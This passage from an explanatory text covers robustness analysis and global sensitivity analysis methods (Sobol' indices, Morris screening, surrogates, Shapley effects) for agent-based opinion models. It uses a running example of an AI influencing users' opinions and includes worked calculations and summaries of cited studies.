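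Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* raises a different objection to Schupbach. The proof that a new model adds support assumes that, if the favoured explanation is right, the new model is almost certain to give the result. But a modeller can be almost certain of this only if they already think the changed assumption hardly matters, in which case they learn little from changing it. Lehtinen keeps the idea of eliminating suspects but drops the requirement of near-certainty. On his account, the gain is largest when the modeller seriously suspected that the result depended on an assumption and it turns out not to.

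### What is the probability of a derivation?

The Bayesian example gave no source for its probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. For a scale, they could be estimated by weighing known objects and counting the errors. It is much less clear what they mean for a model. Algebra guarantees that repeated averaging closes the gap, so the model produces this result with probability 1 whether or not real people behave that way.

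Standard probability theory makes the problem worse because it assumes a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from any set of assumptions and so would learn nothing from a derivation. Lehtinen reports that Orzack and Sober, together with Brian McLoone, renewed their criticism on these grounds in 2025, arguing that the existing defences of robustness treat a logical truth as if it were new evidence.

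Lehtinen replies that real modellers don't know what their assumptions imply until they work it out, so their beliefs can reasonably change when they do. He proposes two rules. If modellers derive a result from a new combination of assumptions, they should become more confident that each of those assumptions is needed for the result. If they derive the result without a certain assumption, they should conclude that that assumption is not needed, at least within that family of models. Both rules concern beliefs about what follows from the assumptions, so the increase in confidence is not yet empirical.

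Agreement between unrealistic models can be evidence only if the models have an indirect connection to data. Lehtinen argued in 2016 that Orzack and Sober were right about direct evidence, but that a model usually has many results, some of which can be checked. Climate models, for example, reproduce past temperatures and predict future warming. If robustness analysis shows that both results depend on the same core assumptions, the temperature record indirectly supports the prediction. Even then, he says, the added support may never be very strong.

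One could also read the 0.9 and 0.3 as how often models built by competent people give a certain result when it is true and when it is false. Nobody has compiled these frequencies for models of social influence, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. If the second number were 0.6 instead of 0.3, agreement among three independent models would raise the probability that the result is true from 0.5 to only 0.77. If modellers adjusted their assumptions until the expected result appeared, both numbers would be close to 1 and agreement would be almost no evidence.

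The numbers also can't come from running a simulation many times. If 900 of 1,000 runs end in polarization, the model produces polarization about 90% of the time, given its random starting points and meetings. This doesn't mean that a real population has a 90% chance of polarizing. Unlike repeating an experiment, which can reveal something new about the world, repeating a simulation only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves.

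### Listing what the models share

The two sides disagree about how much evidence agreement between models provides, but both recognize that it cannot support an assumption that all the models share. A practical test that doesn't require probabilities is therefore to list what the agreeing models have in common and check whether anyone has tested it.

The three AI models all assume that the AI's influence doesn't depend on how far its position is from the user's, that both users are equally susceptible, and that the AI takes the same position with both. The table shows what happens to the gap of 0.40 when a modeller replaces each assumption in turn.

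| Shared assumption | Replacement | Final gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance makes no difference | Bounded confidence with ε = 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Users are equally susceptible | Anchored rule, with s = 0.1 for the user at 0.2 and s = 0.5 for the user at 0.6 | 0.44 |
| The AI takes the same position with everyone | The AI repeats each user's own opinion | 0.40 |

With bounded confidence, the nearer user moves to 0.8 and the other stays at 0.2, so the AI widens the gap between them. Unequal susceptibility also widens the gap, and an AI that agrees with everyone leaves it unchanged. The original three models agreed because they shared three assumptions that affect the result and differed only in the weight of the first opinion, which does not.

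Each of the three needs a different kind of evidence. Experiments can show whether people discount views far from their own, and repeated measurements of the same people can show how much they differ in susceptibility. A researcher can test whether an AI takes the same position with everyone by asking it the same question from many users' accounts.

The list will never be complete, because the assumptions everyone in a field makes are the hardest to notice. All the models here, including the replacements, represent an opinion as a single number and ignore the two users' influence on each other. It helps to have someone from outside the field draw up the list, or to try building the model in a different framework and note what has to change.

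Another useful test is to remove the supposed cause and see whether the result disappears. Lehtinen describes how climate scientists run their models without the rise in carbon dioxide. The models then typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1 °C, which is evidence that carbon dioxide causes the warming in the full models. If a result still appears without its supposed cause, something else in the models is producing it.

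If models share an assumption that nobody has tested, it should be a condition of the conclusion. The three AI models support only the narrower conclusion that an AI brings its users closer together if it takes the same position with all of them and they are equally open to it however far their views start from that position.

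## How does global sensitivity analysis work?

After choosing an updating rule, a modeller still has to set the model's inputs, such as how susceptible people are and how far their views start from the AI's. Most of these values are uncertain. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the uncertain inputs together over their whole ranges to find which ones most affect the model's output.

### Changing one input at a time

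Modellers commonly use a simpler method, varying one input at a time. They set every input to a best guess, change one to its lowest and highest values, and note how the output changes. They then return that input to its best guess and repeat the process with the next. The results are easy to interpret because only the input they varied can have caused the change.

They can also be badly wrong. Suppose a person at 0.2 has one exchange with an AI at 0.8 under bounded confidence. The modeller's best guesses are susceptibility s = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, but either could be anywhere from 0 to 1. With ε at 0.3, the AI is too far away to have any influence, so raising s to 1 changes nothing. With s at 0.1, raising ε to 1 moves the person by 0.06. The modeller would report that susceptibility has no effect and that the person never moves by more than 0.06. But if both inputs are at 1, the person moves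 by 0.6. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

One-at-a-time analysis also misses most of the possible combinations of inputs. If a model has three inputs that each run from 0 to 1, the combinations form a cube. A modeller who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points tested lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, which takes up about half of the cube's volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball takes up only 0.25%, according to a geometric argument in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010). The modeller covers even less than this, because all the points tested lie on ten lines through the centre.

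If the effects of the inputs added up, leaving most of the input space unexplored would do no harm, because the modeller could predict the effect of changing several inputs together from runs that change one at a time. With bounded confidence or repulsion, the effects do not add up.

In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. Of these, 34% changed one input at a time, 41% used a global method, and the rest had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the method clear. One-at-a-time analysis is adequate for a linear model, but the reviewers could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than a tenth of the papers.

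UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) reports Saltelli's earlier and much higher estimate that 96% of analyses in 2014 had this flaw. That estimate came from a computer search for the names of global methods, which misses papers that use a simple global method without naming it. The later review is more reliable because people read the papers, although it covered highly cited papers, which may be better than average.

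Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why the practice persists. Many modellers lack the statistical training for anything else. A model is also more likely to crash when many inputs change at once, which the reviewers consider an advantage because it exposes bugs. Finally, a proper analysis may produce such a wide range of outcomes that the model is of little use to the people who commissioned it.

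### Dividing up the variance

Ilya Sobol' published the best-known global method in 1993. It measures uncertainty by the variance, which is the average squared distance of the output from its mean. The method assumes that the inputs are independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the others.

The modeller first runs the model many times, drawing all the inputs at random from their ranges each time, and calculates the variance of the output, Var(Y). The modeller then holds one input, Xᵢ, at a particular value and averages the output over all values of the other inputs. This average, written E[Y|Xᵢ], is the expected output for that value of Xᵢ. The modeller repeats the calculation for every value of Xᵢ. If the average varies a lot across these values, Xᵢ has a large effect on its own.

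The total variance has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|Xᵢ]) + E[Var(Y|Xᵢ)]

The first part is the variance of those averages. The second is the variance that would remain, on average, if the modeller learned the true value of Xᵢ. The first-order index is the first part as a share of the total:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y|Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Sobol' extended this split to combinations of inputs. Two inputs together may explain more of the variance than the sum of what each explains alone, and the excess is their interaction. Three inputs may have a further interaction that no pair of them accounts for, and so on. If there are k independent inputs, all these pieces add up to the total:

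Var(Y) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…ₖ

Here Vᵢ is Var(E[Y|Xᵢ]), and Vᵢⱼ is Var(E[Y|Xᵢ, Xⱼ]) − Vᵢ − Vⱼ. A model with ten inputs has 1,023 such terms, which is usually too many to estimate (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, *sensobol*, 2022).

In 1996, Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli proposed the total-effect index, which combines all the terms in which an input takes part:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y|X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

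X₋ᵢ stands for every input except Xᵢ. If the modeller knew the values of all these other inputs, any remaining variance would come from Xᵢ, either alone or through its interactions with them. The formula averages this remaining variance over all values of the other inputs.

The input with the highest first-order index is a good candidate for further research, because learning its true value would, on average, reduce the uncertainty in the model's output most. An input with a total effect of zero does not affect the output, so the modeller can fix it at any value in its range.

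### An example by hand

Suppose an AI shifts a person's opinion by

Y = s · d

where s is the person's susceptibility and d is the distance between their opinion and the AI's. This is the shift after one exchange under repeated averaging, and the lasting shift under the anchored rule. Suppose also that s and d are independent and that each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

A number of this kind has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12, and its square has a mean of 1/3. The mean of Y is therefore 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, and the mean of Y² is 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

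Var(Y) = 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144

If s is known but d is not, the expected shift is s/2. The variance of s/2 is 1/48, or 3/144, which is a quarter of the variance of s. So the first-order index of s is 3/7. The formula is symmetric in s and d, so the index of d is also 3/7.

The remaining 1/7 of the variance comes from the interaction. Susceptibility has no effect on a person who already agrees with the AI, and its effect grows as the person's opinion gets further from the AI's.

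If the modeller knows d, the remaining variance is d²/12, which averages 1/36, or 4/144, because d² averages 1/3. Dividing this by the total variance of 7/144 gives s a total effect of 4/7, which is its first-order index of 3/7 plus the interaction of 1/7. The total effects of s and d add up to 8/7 because both include the interaction.

An index describes the average effect of learning an input's value, but learning a particular value can increase the variance instead of reducing it. If the modeller learned that s is 1, the shift would equal d, and its variance would rise from 7/144 to 12/144. If the modeller learned that s is 0, the variance would fall to 0.

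The same method shows that susceptibility (s) matters in the bounded confidence model, although the one-at-a-time analysis found no effect. If s and the confidence bound (ε) are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the first-order index is 0.14 for s and 0.64 for ε, and the interaction index is 0.21. The total-effect index for s, which includes the interaction, is 0.36.

An input can even have a first-order index of zero and still affect the output. Suppose a person starts at 0.5 and the AI's position, a, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The shift is then s · (a − 0.5). Because the AI is equally likely to be on either side of the person, the average shift is zero for every value of s, and the first-order index of s is 0. But its total effect is 1/4, because susceptibility determines how far the person moves in either direction. If a modeller fixed s at 0 because its first-order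 index is 0, the person would never move.

### The indices depend on the ranges

Suppose researchers measure susceptibility and find that it always lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Its mean is still 1/2, but its variance falls from 1/12 to 1/300. In the example with Y = s · d, the first-order index of s drops from 0.43 to 0.04 and the index of d rises to 0.95, even though the model has not changed.

The likelihood of different values within a range also matters. In the last row of the table, s again ranges from 0 to 1, but the probability falls steadily as s increases, reaching zero at 1.

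| Susceptibility, s | First-order index of s | First-order index of d | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1, all values equally likely | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 to 0.6, all values equally likely | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 0 to 1, low values more likely | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

An index of 0.04 therefore means that the remaining uncertainty about s contributes little to the uncertainty about the shift, though susceptibility may still matter in persuasion. In a 2017 preprint of their review, Saltelli and colleagues list this dependence on ranges among the properties that a good method should have. It makes sense if the ranges come from measurements, because an input already measured precisely needs no further study.

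But the ranges are often guesses. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) cites earlier work in which changing the assumed distributions changed the ranking of the inputs, and presents a method for measuring how much the indices depend on such assumptions. Someone could also deliberately make it look as if differences in susceptibility hardly matter by choosing a narrow range for s. Without long-term data on people who use AI assistants, the indices of a long-term model mean little unless its author states and justifies the ranges.

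### Estimating the indices from simulations

Few agent-based models are simple enough to analyse by hand, so modellers estimate the indices from simulation runs. A direct approach would be to fix one input, run the model 1,000 times with random values of the others, average the output, and repeat for 1,000 values of the fixed input. That would take a million runs for each input.

Saltelli's sampling scheme needs far fewer, because it uses the same runs for several purposes. The modeller draws two random tables, A and B, with N rows each and one column for every input. Each row contains the inputs for one run. For each input, the modeller then makes another table by copying A and replacing that input's column with the one from B. With Y = s · d, the first row of each table might be:

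| Table | s | d | Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| A with s from B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| A with d from B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The first and third rows differ only in s, so s alone must be responsible for the difference of 0.45 between their outputs. Half the square of this difference is 0.10. Over many rows, the average of this quantity approaches 1/36, which is the variance that remains when the modeller knows d. Dividing it by Var(Y) gives the total effect, 4/7. In general,

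Tᵢ ≈ Σ (Y from A − Y from A with Xᵢ from B)² / (2N · Var(Y))

where the sum runs over all N rows. This formula is due to Michiel Jansen, and *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) found it to be among the most accurate.

To estimate the first-order index, the modeller compares B with the table that takes s from B, because the two have only s in common. If their outputs tend to be high together and low together, s must have an effect of its own. The modeller multiplies the output from B by the difference between the outputs in the third and first rows, here 0.28 · 0.45 = 0.126. The average of this product over many rows approaches 1/48, and dividing it by Var(Y) gives a first-order index of 3/7.

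The scheme uses k + 2 tables with N rows each, so it takes N(k + 2) runs. For example, *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models* (Rohr and Nardini, 2025) varied ten inputs of a tumour model with N = 512, which required 6,144 combinations of inputs. With N = 1,000, it would have required 12,000. Agent-based models also involve chance, so a modeller might run each combination 20 times and average the results, which makes 240,000 runs. If each run takes a minute, a single processor needs about 167 days.

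Modellers can save some of this time by drawing the tables from a quasi-random sequence. Its points cover the input space more evenly than random points, which tend to form clumps and leave gaps.

### Cheaper methods

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a quick way to screen out inputs that hardly matter. The modeller starts from a random combination of input values and changes one input at a time by a fixed step, keeping each change, until every input has changed once. The change in output divided by the size of the step is the input's elementary effect at that point. With k inputs, each such path covers k + 1 combinations, and modellers typically use 10 to 50 paths. Ten inputs therefore take 110 to 550 combinations instead of 12,000.

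The method changes one input at a time, but Saltelli and colleagues count it as global because it does so from many different starting points. If Y = s · d, the elementary effect of s equals d. Over many paths it averages about 0.5, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.3. A standard deviation well above zero means the input's effect depends on the starting point. This may be due to an interaction or a curved response, and the method doesn't distinguish between the two.

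The average can mislead if an input sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it. When the AI may be on either side of the person, the elementary effects of s are positive as often as negative and cancel out. *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) therefore averages the absolute values of the effects, which here gives about 0.25 instead of 0. If the two averages are equally large, all the effects have the same sign as the ordinary average.

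The rankings are approximate. Campolongo and colleagues tested their version on a function with nine inputs in three groups, whose total effects were 0.44, 0.43 and 0.39. With ten paths, the method identified the most important group but put the other two in the wrong order. This is accurate enough to decide which inputs to drop before a fuller analysis, since an input with a total effect of 0.39 is too important to drop.

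Another way to save time is to build a surrogate, a fast statistical approximation of the simulation. The modeller runs the simulation for a limited number of combinations of input values, fits the surrogate to the results and calculates the indices from the surrogate's predictions. *Global sensitivity/uncertainty analysis for agent-based models* (Fonoberova, Fonoberov and Mezić, 2013) applies this approach to a simulation of crime and policing. It explains that calculating the indices directly is often impractical because advanced agent-based models have tens to thousands of inputs and a single run can take minutes.

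*A Bounded Confidence Approach to Understanding User Participation in Peer Production Systems* (Ciampaglia, 2011) used a surrogate to analyse an opinion model. The model simulates a community like Wikipedia, in which users and pages each have a position between 0 and 1, which might represent a style of writing. When a user edits a page within a distance ε of their own position, the two positions move closer together. Users who repeatedly encounter pages outside that distance tend to leave sooner. The model's output is the average time users stay.

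Ciampaglia varied ten inputs but ran the simulation for only 50 combinations, ten times each. He fitted a Gaussian process to the 50 averages. This kind of surrogate predicts the output for an untried combination from the results for similar ones, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The confidence distance ε had a first-order index of 0.65 and a total effect of 0.73. How long a user stays if every edit succeeds had a total effect of 0.23. The other eight inputs, including the speed at which positions change, the popularity of pages and the rate at which new users arrive, made little difference, with total effects of at most 0.03.

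Fifty combinations are few for a space with ten dimensions, and any errors in the surrogate carry over into the indices. But two other statistical methods gave similar results, and the gap between ε and nearly all the other inputs is too large for moderate errors to close. The result also depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Ciampaglia varied ε only from 0 to 0.5, because higher values made no noticeable difference, and he examined only established communities. He thought the speed of change might matter more while a community is forming.

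A surrogate's form must also suit the simulation and the available data. Norton, Bergman and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations*, review options from simple polynomials to neural networks, which can capture complicated relationships but usually need a lot of data. They warn that many statistical surrogates assume the output changes smoothly with the inputs, which is false if the simulation has tipping points.

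### Inputs that depend on each other

Sobol's decomposition requires independent inputs, but real characteristics are often correlated. For instance, people who are easily influenced by an AI may already hold views close to its position. When inputs are correlated, the output variance no longer divides neatly into separate effects and interactions.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model's output is s and that a second input, trust in the AI, always has the same value as s. Knowing either input is enough to know the output, so both have a first-order index of 1, which would normally mean that each explains all the variation in the output. Once the modeller knows one input, the other adds no information, so both have a total effect of 0, which would normally mean that neither matters.

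*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) examines a solution that the statistician Art Owen adapted from game theory, where the Shapley value is used to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. The modeller imagines learning the inputs' values one at a time and records how much additional variance in the model's output each input explains. An input's Shapley effect is its average contribution over all possible orders.

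In the extreme case, whichever input comes first explains all of the output's variance and the other explains none, so each has a Shapley effect of 1/2. If the inputs are independent, an input's Shapley effect is its first-order index plus an equal share of each interaction it is involved in. For Y = s · d, that is 3/7 + 1/14 = 1/2 for each input. Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1, so they are easy to use for ranking inputs.

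Shapley effects can still mislead someone who is looking for causes. In the extreme case, they attribute half the output variance to trust, although the model's formula doesn't contain it. An intervention that raised trust without changing susceptibility would have no effect on the output. Shapley effects also take a lot of computation, and Iooss and Prieur recommend using a surrogate when the model is slow to run.

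### What the indices cannot show

Because variance is an average of squares, the indices don't show whether an input raises or lowers the output. If the AI in the example drove people away, so that Y = −s · d, every index would be the same. To find the direction, a modeller can plot the output against the input or use Morris's elementary effects.

The indices don't measure the size of the output. Dividing every output by 1,000 would leave them unchanged, so an input could have an index of 0.9 even in a model where the AI hardly influences anyone. A modeller should therefore report the range of outcomes as well.

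Another limitation, according to Rohr and Nardini, is that the indices are averages over all combinations of inputs, so they can't identify the values that lead to a particular pattern. For example, a high index for ε does not show whether polarization occurs at low or high values of ε. Their method sorts the simulated outcomes into groups with similar patterns, then examines which input values produced each group.

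Sensitivity analysis cannot reveal the effect of a mechanism that the model leaves out, however many runs it uses. Suppose a person starts at 0.2, and the AI's position and the person's susceptibility are drawn independently and uniformly, the first from 0.2 to 1 and the second from 0 to 1. Under the anchored rule, the person ends at 0.2 + s · d, where s is susceptibility and d is the distance from the person's starting position to the AI's position. The added constant and the shorter range of d do not change the indices, so susceptibility and the AI's position each have a first-order index of 3/7, as before.

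Repeated averaging leaves out the anchor, so the person ends at the AI's position for any susceptibility s above 0. The AI's position therefore has a sensitivity index of 1, and susceptibility has an index of 0.

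## What goes wrong with sensitivity analysis in agent-based models of opinion?

Unlike the formulas in the worked examples so far, most agent-based models of opinion can give different outputs for the same inputs, because chance decides who meets whom. A small change in an input can also turn consensus into polarization, and a modeller could measure many different features of the final population. For these reasons, a modeller can calculate a sensitivity index correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

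### A decisive input with an index of zero

A simulation's random number generator starts from a number called a seed. Repeating a run with the same seed gives the same result, while a new seed changes who meets whom. According to *Global sensitivity analysis and Wasserstein spaces* (2020), earlier work mostly averaged the output over many runs and then analysed how the average depends on the inputs.

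Suppose an input x is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If x = 0, the population always ends in agreement at 0.5. If x = 1, it ends in agreement at 0 in half of the runs and at 1 in the other half. The average final opinion is 0.5 in both cases, so x has a first-order index of 0, even though x alone determines whether the population ends up moderate or extreme.

Counting the seed as another input seems to solve this. The seed then acts like a coin that sets the output to 1 (heads) or 0 (tails) when x = 1. Over all runs, the output is 0.5 half of the time and 0 and 1 a quarter of the time each, so its variance is 1/8. If the coin lands heads, the output is 0.5 or 1 depending on x, and the variance is 1/16. The variance is also 1/16 for tails. The total effect of x is therefore (1/16) / (1/8) = 0.5.

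But a seed is an odd input. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Intrinsic Stochasticity for Discrete Fracture Network* (2023), a paper on simulating cracks in rock, argues that nobody can observe or control the seed and that the distance between two seeds has no meaning.

An input's total effect can depend on how the program uses its random numbers, even when the input doesn't change the odds of any outcome. Let w be 0 or 1, and suppose a fair coin flip decides whether the population ends at 0 or 1, whatever the value of w. If the program uses the flip in the same way for both values of w, the total effect of w is 0. If the code reverses the flip when w = 1, the total effect is 1. In real simulations, changing an input often changes the order in which the program uses its random numbers, so the same seed gives unrelated outcomes for the two values of w. The total effect of w is then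 0.5, the same as for x.

It is safer to calculate one set of indices for the average of the runs and another for their variance, as *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) describes. The variance between runs is 0 when x = 0 and 0.25 when x = 1, so x explains all the differences in variance. The variance is always 0.25 for w, so w explains none of them.

Distributions can differ even when their means and variances are the same. Runs that are equally likely to end anywhere between 0 and 1 have the same mean and variance as runs that are equally likely to end at 0.21 or 0.79. To tell these apart, the modeller has to compare whole distributions. The PAWN method does this by calculating the share of runs that end at or below each opinion, first with all inputs varying and then with one input fixed, and recording the largest gap between the two shares.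 In the example with x, a quarter of all runs end below 0.5. None do if x = 0, and half do if x = 1, so the largest gap is 0.25 for both values of x.

| Measure | x, which decides the kind of outcome | w, which makes no difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-order index | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect, with the seed as an input | 0.5 | 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the code |
| Share of the differences in variance between runs | 1 | No differences to explain |
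| Largest gap between distributions | 0.25 | 0 |

Whole-distribution measures don't always change the ranking of inputs. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) tested a stochastic model with five inputs, one of which explained 65% of the variation in the mean and 75% of the variation in the standard deviation. A whole-distribution measure also ranked that input first. A high value on such a measure doesn't show whether the input shifts the outcomes, spreads them out or splits them into groups.

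A modeller can also calculate a separate set of indices for each seed and report how much they vary, as *Efficient computation of Sobol' indices for stochastic models* (2016) does. With the seed fixed, only x can change the output, so x gets an index of 1 for every seed. A modeller who averages the output over the seeds first would find that x has no effect. A report therefore has to state whether the modeller averaged the runs before or after calculating the indices.

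### Outcomes that jump

Under bounded confidence, a person at 0.2 who keeps talking to an AI at 0.8 stays at 0.2 if the confidence threshold ε is below 0.6 and ends at 0.8 otherwise. A modeller who varies ε from 0 to 0.5 will find no effect. If the range is 0 to 1, ε explains all the variance, and the average final opinion is 0.44, although no one ends up there.

Chance often matters most near the threshold for polarization, where some runs polarize and others don't. If 20% of runs polarize, a modeller who does five runs has about a one in three chance of seeing no polarization.

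One remedy is to use the share of runs that polarize as the output. The indices then show which inputs determine whether a run polarizes. The modeller can analyse the polarized runs separately to find what determines the distance between the camps. But some combinations of inputs rarely lead to polarization, so selecting the polarized runs can make the inputs correlated, and Sobol's method assumes they are independent.

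### What to measure, and when

The three populations in this table have the same average opinion.

| Final population | Mean | Standard deviation | Clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Five equal groups at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 5 |
| Two equal groups at 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 |

The measured effect of an input depends on which output is analyzed. An input that turns five moderate groups into two extreme ones would increase division as measured by the standard deviation of opinions, but reduce it as measured by the number of clusters. An analysis of the mean opinion can miss an input's effect entirely. Pairwise meetings under bounded confidence preserve the average opinion, so the confidence threshold ε has no effect on the mean, even though it largely determines how many clusters remain.

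The time of measurement matters as well. Take the earlier example in which susceptibility s and initial distance d each range from 0 to 1. Under repeated averaging, the person has moved by d · (1 − (1 − s)ᵗ) after t exchanges. The first-order indices change as follows:

| Exchanges | Susceptibility, s | Initial distance, d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

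After a hundred exchanges, susceptibility hardly matters because nearly everyone has reached the AI's position.

Bazyleva, Garibay and Roy (2024), in *Trajectory-based global sensitivity analysis in multiscale models*, found the same problem in a predator-prey model. The sensitivity indices of its two uncertain inputs rose and fell over time, and which input ranked higher depended on whether the output was the number of prey or predators. Two modellers who calculated the indices at different times could therefore disagree about which input to measure more precisely.

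They solve this by analysing the whole course of each run. They arrange each run's output over time as a table of numbers, then use a technique called diffusion maps to place runs with similar courses close together in a space with few coordinates. A polynomial surrogate predicts each coordinate from the inputs, and its coefficients give the sensitivity indices. In the predator-prey model, the two inputs were about equally important, as the team expected from the form of the equations. They also applied the method to a simulation of COVID-19, combining five outputs, and to a model of poverty, where they analysed individuals, communities and the whole population separately.

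Bazyleva and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinates are hard to interpret. For example, an input might have an index of 0.6 for a coordinate that has no name. A single ranking for the whole run is also not always what a modeller needs. A modeller who wants to know whether people's values will still differ after ten years needs the ranking at ten years. The team did not test the method on an opinion model.

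### Starting with one input at a time

In 2016, ten Broeke and colleagues compared three sensitivity analysis methods on a simple agent-based model in which agents compete for food that grows and spreads across a grid. The model has 15 inputs, and the output was the number of surviving agents.

An extended one-at-a-time study was the most useful for understanding the model. The team tried 11 values across each input's range, with ten runs per value, and plotted the results. For 11 of the 15 inputs, the population collapsed to zero at some point in the range. The second method, a regression, fitted the output poorly because many runs ended in extinction and a few produced huge populations. In a sample of 1,000 input combinations, the 14 largest populations accounted for a quarter of the variance.

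Sobol's method showed that interactions between inputs caused more than half of the variance, which one-at-a-time plots can't reveal. But even after 17,000 runs, some estimates of the Sobol indices were very imprecise. The indices also didn't show why an input mattered. The cost of harvesting food, for instance, was influential, but only the plots showed that it both caused collapses and changed the size of surviving populations.

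Ten Broeke and colleagues recommended starting with an extended one-at-a-time study. They used its plots to find thresholds and curved responses, and advised adding a global method to study interactions. This is compatible with Saltelli and colleagues' criticism of one-at-a-time analysis, which applies to modellers who stop there and use the results to rank the inputs or declare a conclusion robust.

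In the earlier example of one exchange with an AI under bounded confidence, susceptibility seemed to have no effect because the modeller tested it only at ε = 0.3. Plotting the results over the whole range of ε would reveal a small jump at 0.6. The modeller could then repeat the test at ε = 0.7 and find that susceptibility does have an effect. Such plots would still miss a threshold that appears only when two inputs change together, so a global analysis is needed too.

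### Rules as inputs

All these methods vary numbers, but the choice of updating rule may matter more than any number. Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, propose a protocol that also covers rules. The modeller chooses

1. the output,
2. the goal, such as ranking the inputs or testing whether a conclusion is robust,
3. the elements of the model to vary,
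4. the method,
5. the values to try, and
6. a way to display the results.

The modeller treats a rule as a categorical input, whose values are names instead of numbers. The modeller then runs the model with every combination of rules and numerical values.

The protocol was demonstrated on the garbage can model, a classic simulation of organizations in which people, problems, solutions and opportunities to decide meet by chance. The demonstration covered 11,664 combinations of three rules and seven numerical parameters, each run with 100 random seeds. The output was the share of decisions that solved a problem, which averaged about 10%. The most influential input was the rule that set whether important problems had access to more decisions than unimportant ones.

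The team also tested two conjectures. The first was that such a hierarchy of problems reduces the share of decisions that solve something, and they found no statistically significant exception. The second was that more opportunities to decide increase this share. It was true on average but failed in 26.5% of the comparisons. With a hierarchy of problems it always held, and without one it held only 47% of the time. (With thousands of comparisons, some exceptions will look significant by chance, but chance would not put them all on one side like this.)

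The protocol also works for the person at 0.2 and the AI at 0.8. If a modeller combines the four updating rules with susceptibilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the choice of rule explains 96% of the variance in the person's final opinion, susceptibility explains 1%, and the interaction between the two explains 3%. These figures depend on which rules are included and how they are weighted. Equal weights simplify the calculation but don't imply that the rules are equally plausible. Borgonovo and colleagues add that there is no clear boundary between varying a rule and building a different model.

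### What analyses of opinion models found

Weinans, Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Drivers of Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 100 people who each have an opinion and a more slowly changing value, by which they judge new information. People try to agree with contacts whose values are similar to their own and to disagree with the others. They also make and break links. At each step, some people consider a random new opinion and adopt it if it fits better with their contacts. An input called temperature sets how often they also adopt an opinion that fits worse.

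The team classified each final population as consensus, co-existence (a wide range of opinions without separate groups) or polarization. They used the share of runs that ended in each state as the output, which avoids averaging over different kinds of outcome. They ran the model ten times for each of 10,000 combinations of inputs and calculated PAWN indices. The table shows the six most influential inputs.

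| Input | Consensus | Co-existence | Polarization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Maximum number of contacts | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Number of people who may change their opinion per step | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Probability of making or breaking a link | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Difference in opinion at which people break links | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Difference in values at which people start to disagree on purpose | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

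Temperature has the most influence on all three states (polarization, consensus and co-existence). To find the direction of its effect, Weinans and colleagues varied one input at a time, as ten Broeke and colleagues advise, and ran the model 100 times per value. Most populations polarized at low temperatures. Consensus was most common at a temperature of 0.5, and co-existence became the most common state at higher temperatures. The team suggests that moderate randomness frees people from closed groups.

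The one-at-a-time study also shows how a sensitivity index can understate an input's effect. The probability of making or breaking a link has an index of only 0.01 for consensus. But when the other inputs were at their default values, consensus was the most likely outcome at very low probabilities, and most populations polarized above 0.025. This change happens in a tiny part of the input's range of 0 to 1, so it has little weight in a global average. If real friendships rarely end, that part of the range may be the most relevant.

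With only ten runs per combination, the standard error of an estimated probability can also be as high as 0.16. The gap between temperature and the other inputs is probably reliable, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 further down the table are not.

In *Ideologically Motivated Biases in a Multiple Issues Opinion Model*, Maciel and Martins (2019) varied six inputs in a model where people have opinions on up to ten issues. People trust others less the more they differ from them. The researchers tried three versions of this rule, in which a person compares

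- both people's opinions on the issue under discussion,
- both people's average opinions over all issues, or
- the other person's opinion on the issue with their own average.

Under all three rules, how much people's average opinions differed across the population depended most on σ, people's uncertainty about their own opinions, which makes them easier to influence. The number of issues and the amount of random noise also mattered. The size of the population and the share of stubborn people, which ranged from 0 to 10%, made no visible difference.

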